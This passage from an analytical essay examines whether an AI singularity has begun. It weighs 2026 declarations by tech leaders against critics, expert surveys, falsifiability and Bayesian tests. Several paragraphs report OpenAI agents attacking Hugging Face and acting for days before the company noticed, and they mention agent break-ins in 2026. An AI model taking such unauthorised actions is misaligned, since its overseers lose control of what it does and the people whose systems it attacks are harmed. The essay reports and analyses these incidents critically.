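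Their stronger point is that people still start each round of improvement. Shivam describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

Riemer and Peter also say that asking whether AI or a human is more intelligent "does not compute", because no single scale applies to both. That seems too strong. If nobody could ever make the comparison, no evidence could show that a singularity had happened, however much the world changed. People can still compare AI with humans at particular tasks, including AI research, and Riemer and Peter make task comparisons themselves.

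Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, people would lose control of AI, and AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to complete a task people had assigned, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Marcus sets a higher bar, treating the singularity as a step beyond AGI. He thinks even AGI should match the best human experts at ten tasks he devised with the researcher Miles Brundage. Live Science reports that these include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery.

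| | Recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemer and Peter require | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a result |
| Jackson requires | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, and AI's own goals |
| Marcus requires | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Altman claimed (June 2025) | A "larval version" | "Close" | No |
| Huang claimed (March 2026) | No | No, only AGI | No |
| Hassabis claimed (May 2026) | No | No | No |
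| Musk claimed (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Altman claimed (July 2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the speakers clearly claimed to have seen what the critics require. Altman came closest in 2025, when he was most specific about what he meant. The two declarations of July 2026 are the boldest and the hardest to check, because neither Musk nor Altman said what evidence would show that they were false.

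### Who agreed and who did not

Business Insider asked several researchers about Altman's July remark, and Shivam summarises their answers. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that even Altman didn't believe AI had crossed the threshold. A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. That is a good objection if a singularity requires AI to take over the research. Altman could reply that his gentle singularity begins much earlier, but then he would be using "singularity" for what most people would call progress.

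Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." His denial probably deserves extra weight because he is known for warning that people won't be able to control superintelligence and has little reason to play down AI's progress. The economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything". His point matters for Jackson's test, but a system that wants nothing could still design its successor if somebody told it to.

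Marcus added that employers who boast of replacing staff with AI often quietly rehire people, and that humans can still switch AI off. Rehiring shows little about research inside an AI company. The ability to switch AI off is more relevant, at least to anyone who defines the singularity by a loss of control.

James Barrat, who has written books warning about advanced AI, was the only person in Shivam's summary who agreed with Altman. He said the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had "slipped from our control". OpenAI's agents did act for days before the company understood what they were doing, which supports his claim about that incident but doesn't show that people have lost control of AI in general. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the test environment wasn't properly isolated. He also thought that AI improving itself was "a thing slowly arriving",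 though he compared it to people using tools to make better tools.

Van Rooyen reports that two South African experts agreed on a test, but Steven Sidley thought AI had passed it and Benjamin Rosman thought it had not. Their disagreement was about the facts, so better data on AI research might settle it.

Many researchers at the AI companies seem to have been more cautious than Altman. In July, more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development, in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can track. People who believed the singularity had already begun would probably have asked for a slowdown at once, though the request was not about whether it had.

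Denials that rest on one benchmark are likely to need revising, and some are already out of date. Live Science noted that the best AI system had scored 30.2 per cent on the ARC-AGI test on 24 July, while humans score close to 100. On 3 September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on its standard setup and 99.9 per cent on another that used features designed by OpenAI.

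### What the speakers stand to gain

Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Fortune looked for an answer in Nvidia's share price, which fell 2 per cent on the first day of trading after the September declaration and 0.3 per cent after the one in March. The magazine said investors might not have believed Huang, but offered this as only one possible explanation. They might also have believed him when the share price already reflected the good news, so the falls are weak evidence of whether investors believed him.

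Altman has a stake in both of his claims. He runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-interface company in which OpenAI has invested. OpenAI says he co-founded it in "a personal capacity". Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* puts the company's funding at $252 million and connects it with Silicon Valley's hope of fusing humans and machines. Altman's 2016 remark came long before Merge Labs, so the company can't explain why he first made the claim, but it gives him a reason to keep making it.

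Riemer and Peter point out that OpenAI may also benefit if people see the Hugging Face attack as an AI system going rogue, because they may then pay less attention to the company's poor security.

The sceptics have interests too. Riemer and Peter direct Sydney Executive Plus, which teaches executives about subjects such as AI, and they end their article by calling for guardrails, governance and "most of all, education". Marcus is a well-known critic of the AI industry and would lose some credibility if Altman were right. He and Altman have also quarrelled in public. Wilkins reports in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic* that after Marcus criticised *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wondered whether Marcus was a troll or "just extremely intellectually dishonest".

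All of this affects how much their statements should change other people's minds, but it doesn't show that anyone is wrong. Suppose the head of an AI company had a 90 per cent chance of declaring a singularity if one had begun, and a 60 per cent chance if AI was only advancing quickly. One declaration would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and five independent declarations would have a combined ratio of about 7.6. But Musk and Altman spoke within three days of each other, after the same news, so the second declaration probably added very little evidence.

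### The claim that AI is already at the human level

A more careful argument that people have overlooked something appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in a comment called *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego. They argued that current AI systems already have general intelligence, though not superintelligence, and that people had seen the evidence without recognising what it showed, partly because definitions of general intelligence are so vague.

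Chen and colleagues mainly argue that people should judge machines as they judge one another. Nobody can inspect another person's intelligence directly, so people infer it from what others say and do. They also don't expect anyone to be good at everything, since no physicist is equally good at law, poetry and chess. The paper cites a Turing test in which judges compared GPT-4.5 with a person and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time.

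Seth thinks such experiments test "human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He also thinks AGI has to be good at all cognitive tasks, and he told Live Science that AI was very good at coding and mathematical proofs but much weaker at common-sense reasoning. Chen and colleagues can reply that humans are uneven too, which is a fair answer to a demand for perfection. But the pattern still matters, because an employer can't safely assume that an AI system that writes excellent proofs also has everyday common sense, as they usually can with a person.

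Riemer and Peter's objection that AI has no body seems weaker, because an illness can leave someone almost unable to move without making them less intelligent. Bostrom's point about learning is harder to answer. He told Business Insider that using current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". That would rule out general intelligence only if the term includes learning from long experience.

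If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI could arrive without people agreeing that it had. But it wouldn't follow that AI had started to improve itself or had surpassed human intelligence.

### Surveys of experts

The best-known surveys ask when AI will reach some level, not whether it already has. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. On average, the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

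When the question was about machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be similar. The 69-year gap shows how much the answer can depend on the wording. The date for all tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. Vesti.bg still cited the 2047 date when it reported Altman's remark in July 2026, although the researchers had answered before any of the systems behind his claim existed.

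Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what people would adopt, so a machine could meet the definition inside a laboratory before the public heard of it. Another survey question was about the argument that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of those who answered gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct.

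The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which excludes this kind of secret. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the strong forecasters' is 2047. The experts' two figures imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

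For this panel, AGI counts as having arrived only when most panellists accept that it has, so by definition it can't arrive without their noticing. If somebody built it in 2040 and most panellists accepted this only in 2043, the correct answer would be 2043, so each forecast combines the date of arrival with the delay in recognising it. The remaining 20 per cent covers both the possibility that nobody builds AGI this century and the possibility that somebody does but the panel never agrees.

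### How forecasting platforms decide

Forecasting platforms need questions they can settle, so they replace vague terms with lists of tests. Metaculus, where anyone can submit forecasts, asks when someone will first devise, test and publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system. A single system must pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A second question, about the first "general" system, adds harder tests, such as assembling a model car. On 26 July 2026, the day after Altman's declaration, the forecasts were August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second, with 1,800 to 1,900 forecasters on each.

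The developers can show that a system passes or credibly state that it would. If people dispute the result, Metaculus can appoint a council to decide. This works well for settling forecasts, but it causes a delay. A company that keeps its system secret won't resolve either question, and a company that releases one may see no reason to teach it an old video game. The question about weakly general AI could therefore stay open for years after a system could pass.

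Some prediction markets have avoided these tests by asking whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. An announcement is much easier to verify, but a declaration by Altman could settle the bet even if it were false.

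## Why such claims are hard to prove or disprove

An announcement can settle a bet about a singularity, but it can't establish whether one has happened. That is hard to establish partly because people on both sides often make claims that no observation could contradict.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory has to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. Popper later complained that Freud's and Adler's psychological theories were not falsifiable. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. Followers of either theory could explain both actions, so neither action could test it. Someone who believes in a hidden singularity can also explain opposite results, attributing a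 jump in AI test scores to self-improvement and flat scores to a company withholding its best models.

Popper's test is too strict for claims about probability. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance may still have been right even if the day stays dry. The likelihood ratio works better in such cases because an observation can count against a claim without refuting it.

### Missing dates and vague thresholds

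Nobody can refute the forecast that a singularity will happen one day, because it has no deadline. This mostly puts sceptics at a disadvantage, since no number of uneventful years will prove them right. One clear case would refute the opposite claim, that a singularity will never happen, but nobody could ever confirm it.

Some believers have predicted when the singularity would happen. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello collected several of these dates for their chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). Good predicted 2000, and Yudkowsky, writing in 1996, predicted 2021. Both dates have passed without any generally accepted singularity. Like the 1960 population forecast, their predictions could at least turn out to be wrong.

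A prediction with a date is still hard to test if its threshold is unclear. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes Vinge's prediction that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years. He presented it in March 1993, so the deadline was March 2023. A supporter could say that the necessary chips and methods existed by then and that people only had to use them properly. A critic could say that nobody had created a superhuman intelligence, so there was no reason to think that anybody had the means. The threshold is too vague to settle which of them is right.

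Putting a number on such a claim doesn't necessarily make it easier to prove or disprove. Lara and colleagues based their 83 per cent on a list of AI's successes. Each success either raised the probability or, if it was irrelevant, left it unchanged, so nothing on the list could lower it. They left out failures, such as tasks that researchers had tried for decades to automate without success. Someone who recorded only the tosses that came up heads could use the same method to show that any coin was biased.

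### Denials that survive every success

Sceptics can protect their claims too, by changing what counts as intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. Eden recalls that in the 1970s most experts did not expect computers to play chess or the quiz game *Jeopardy!* competently any time soon. Computers went on to beat the champions at both, and people stopped treating either game as a sign of real intelligence. Eden adds that critics of superintelligence often dismiss each new ability as a minor application of old technology in a system that is still narrow and brittle. This makes it hard for believers to prove their case, because a critic can dismiss every success in the same way.

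Dropping a test can still be reasonable. Before 1997, people could sensibly think that a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it without being able to do much else, which showed that chess was a poor test of broad intelligence. Dropping a test becomes suspicious only if the critic never names a better one that a machine could pass. Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are a good example of sceptics naming their tests beforehand.

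Only some of Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's claims could be checked. In 2012 they wrote that a sharp toddler used language far better than any computer, and that no computer could turn a mathematical description of a function into a working program, even for beginners' exercises. Vinge replied in the same volume that the software of the time could probably write such programs. AI systems now hold fluent conversations and complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours, so both pieces of evidence are out of date. They were still good evidence to offer, because people could check whether they remained true.

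Their other standards are much harder to meet. They expected that computers would soon be able to drive every vehicle on the planet, but said that such machines would be "just fast processors". They also refused to count playing better chess than any human or scoring higher on intelligence tests. They wanted a difference between the functions that humans can compute and those that superhuman machines can compute. If they meant this literally, no program on an ordinary computer could qualify. With enough time and memory, an old desktop can compute every function that a new supercomputer can, so better programs would never add to the functions that computers can compute.

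Definitions can protect a denial in the same way, as in Jacobs's reply that an unrecognised singularity is not the one believers hope for.

### When absence of evidence counts

People who believe in a hidden singularity can answer sceptics with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces this saying to British geologists of the 1890s, who were arguing about boulders in England that did not match the local rock. Most geologists thought that glaciers had carried them there, but Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had used some of them as anchors. He asked why, if a glacier had brought them, there was no bank of debris like those glaciers leave at their front edge. Thomas Sheppard answered with the saying, which he credited to another geologist, Dugald Bell.

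Bell himself did not always follow it. Some geologists thought the sea had once covered the land and that floating ice had dropped the boulders. In 1897 Bell objected that the sea would have left traces all over the country, but people had found only a few doubtful ones. He treated the absence of evidence as evidence that the sea had not been there.

The philosopher Elliott Sober explained in 2009 how strongly a lack of evidence counts against a claim. If people would very probably have found evidence were the claim true, finding none counts strongly against it. If they were unlikely to find any even then, finding none still counts against the claim, but so weakly that people can usually ignore it. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false, strictly speaking, but often close to the truth.

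The way people look for evidence also limits what they can conclude from it. Sober discusses the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fishing net with large holes. If the net can't hold fish shorter than ten inches, a catch of long fish doesn't show whether the lake contains short ones. Outsiders who judge AI progress only by released models have a similar problem, because they would see the same models whether or not a company had a much better one in private. Neither sceptics nor believers can therefore use those models as evidence about a recent secret advance.

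Brewer argues that scientists sometimes have good reason to treat absence as evidence even when they had little hope of finding anything. For example, certain rocks may form only when the plates of the Earth's crust move, and the geologist Robert Stern points out that almost none of these rocks are more than about a billion years old. He takes this as evidence that the plates did not move as they do now for much of the time before that. Geologists who disagree have to explain why older examples are so rare. Some say that erosion destroyed them, and others say that the Earth was too hot for them to form. Researchers can investigate both explanations.

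People who believe in a secret intelligence explosion can likewise explain why no employee has talked, how the company pays for the research, and why its products haven't improved faster. Investigators could check each explanation. Brewer's argument is a good reason to ask these questions, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence.

### A worked example

If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a singularity has already begun, and then sees no upheaval around them, how much this should change their estimate depends on the kind of singularity they had in mind.

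A loud singularity would transform the economy and daily life, so the chance that it would leave no visible sign is only 0.05. Without any singularity, the chance of seeing no such sign is 0.98, which leaves a small chance of an upheaval from some other cause. The new probability is

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.005 / 0.887,

or about 0.6 per cent. A quiet singularity would leave no visible sign with a probability of 0.95. Putting 0.95 in place of 0.05 gives 0.095 / 0.977, or about 9.7 per cent.

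The table also shows what would happen if they did see an upheaval:

| Claim (10% at the start) | Chance of no visible sign if true | Probability after no upheaval | Probability after an upheaval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud singularity | 0.05 | 0.6% | 84% |
| Quiet singularity | 0.95 | 9.7% | 22% |

Seeing no sign of a singularity barely lowers the probability of the quiet claim, because the claim predicts little that anyone could observe. For the same reason, an upheaval would support it much less than it would support a claim that predicts one. The quiet claim's probability of 9.7 per cent comes almost entirely from the starting estimate of 10 per cent. Someone who started at one in a thousand would still be at about one in a thousand, so seeing no sign would do almost nothing to bring the two people's estimates closer together. If the singularity were hidden so well that the chance of seeing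 no sign was 0.98 with or without it, the observation would not change either estimate.

People who claimed a loud singularity can't save the claim by saying afterwards that it was a quiet one. Suppose they first gave a singularity a 10 per cent probability, split equally between the loud and quiet kinds. After seeing no upheaval, they should lower the total to about 5.4 per cent, nearly all of it for the quiet kind. Someone who still says 10 per cent has shifted the loud kind's lost probability to the quiet kind, although nothing they saw favours a quiet singularity over none.

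### The charge of faith

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello go further and argue that belief in a coming singularity is a matter of faith. They compare it with belief in the miracles of Christianity, because both concern events that are important, unseen and distant in time. They distinguish three bases for believing in such an event. Rationalists need a logically valid argument whose premises are each at least probable. Empiricists need to have perceived the thing directly, though they may also reason from what they perceived. Fideists believe with little or no evidence. *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an earlier abstract (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011), concludes that people should not take the belief seriously unless they welcome it as "a religious view of the lowest order".

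The 2012 chapter applies this scheme to the argument that Chalmers developed from Good's. Nobody has perceived a superintelligent machine, so the belief is not empiricist. The chapter argues that it is not rationalist either, because the premise that there will be human-level AI is not even probable. Its evidence is that people had studied formal reasoning since Aristotle, yet computers in 2012 still could not program as well as a mediocre beginner. The chapter admits that this "isn't much of an argument", and adds that believers can't know that superhuman intelligence is coming if they can't say how it would differ from human intelligence.

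The point about programming no longer holds, but the complaint about definitions was fair and still applies to Musk's and Altman's declarations in July 2026. Vinge's partial answer was to take a machine that passes the Turing test and run it much faster. He called this "weak superhumanity" and expected real superhuman intelligence to involve much more, but his example at least gives people something to look for.

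The scheme also works badly for beliefs that come in degrees. If an argument needs three independent premises, each with a probability of 60 per cent, the chance that all three are true is only about 22 per cent. A belief could therefore meet the scheme's weakest rationalist standard even though the argument gives it little support. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 10 per cent doesn't need faith, because they don't believe that it will happen. The charge of relying on faith fits best when someone is certain that a singularity has already happened but can't name anything that would look different if it hadn't. Even then, as Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello accept, the charge doesn't show that the claim is false.

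Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* traces the idea of transcendently intelligent computers to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. This origin may explain the idea's appeal, but it is poor evidence about whether the idea is true. Johannes Kepler was looking for God's plan when he found the laws of planetary motion, and the laws are still useful to people who don't share his religion.

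### Preparing for something nobody can test yet

A claim that nobody can test today may still be true. In 1930, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle now called the neutrino, but he feared that nobody would ever detect it. Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956.

People sometimes have to act before a test is possible. Vinge responded to the charge that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith by saying that proof is of little use outside mathematics and that decisive experiments are rarely possible for future technology. He recommended that planners consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. Eden similarly argues that if there is any truth in the concerns about AI, society needs a policy.

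Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on its cost as well as the probability. If it would prevent a loss L in the event of a singularity, it is worth paying for when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of a singularity and C is the cost of preparing. At 9.7 per cent, the loss has to be at least about 10 times the cost. At 0.6 per cent, it has to be roughly 170 times the cost.

However, this reasoning can justify preparing for almost anything if someone imagines a large enough loss. Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem. It therefore seems best to start with cheap measures that would be useful even without a singularity. For example, AI companies could regularly read their agents' records, which would probably have exposed some of the break-ins of 2026 much sooner.

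### How to make the claims testable

A testable claim names a quantity, a threshold, a date, an observer and a result that would count against it. Here is one way to rewrite a claim of a singularity, a claim of a merger and a sceptical claim:

| | A singularity has begun | Regular users have merged with their AI assistants | AI progress still depends on human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Drop in performance when users get an equally capable assistant without their shared records | Human research hours behind a 5-point gain on the index, with no increase in training compute |
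| Threshold | At least 30 points in a year, while training compute grows no more than fivefold | At least half the drop from having no AI, still present after three months | Never less than a tenth of the 2026 level |
| Date | Calendar year 2027 | End of 2030 | End of 2028 |
| Observer | Epoch, with access to unreleased models | Researchers independent of the AI companies | Outside auditors with access to company records |
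| Counts against it | A smaller rise | A smaller drop, or one that fades sooner | One model that took fewer hours |

The thresholds are only suggestions. A rise of 30 points would be about twice the recent yearly pace, and Anthropic's criterion for a dramatic speed-up is a doubling. Limiting the growth of training compute to its historical rate removes one ordinary explanation for a faster rise. Access to unreleased models matters because without it, a believer could explain a disappointing result by saying that the best models were secret.

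Both sides should also say beforehand how likely they think each result is. Suppose they agree that the index would rise by at least 30 points with a probability of 0.8 if a singularity had begun and 0.05 if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio for such a rise would be 16, so someone who had put the chance of a singularity at 10 per cent should raise it to 64 per cent. After a smaller rise, they should lower it to about 2.3 per cent. They would learn far more from either result than someone who believes in a quiet singularity learns from another year without upheaval.

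The merger test compares two assistants because taking AI away entirely can't distinguish a merger from heavy use. Suppose a user scores 80 with their own assistant and 50 with none. If they score 75 with a new assistant, they have lost only 5 of the 30 points, so they mostly depended on AI in general. If they instead score only 60, even after three months with the new assistant, they have lost 20 points, and the history they shared with their own assistant must have mattered a great deal. This would not prove that the user and the assistant had formed a single mind, since a manager might suffer just as much from losing a secretary they had worked with for twenty years. A small loss, however, would be fairly strong evidence against the kind of merger that requires shared memory.

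A single model could refute the sceptical claim, but sceptics would have to agree in advance that such a model counts, whatever they think of its intelligence. Having auditors count hours also removes the need to wait for a panel of experts to agree on what has happened.

Some claims can't go into this table because no observable result could count against them. One example is the claim that a conscious society has replaced the consciousness of its members without changing how they behave. People who disagree about that claim will have to argue about the theory behind it.
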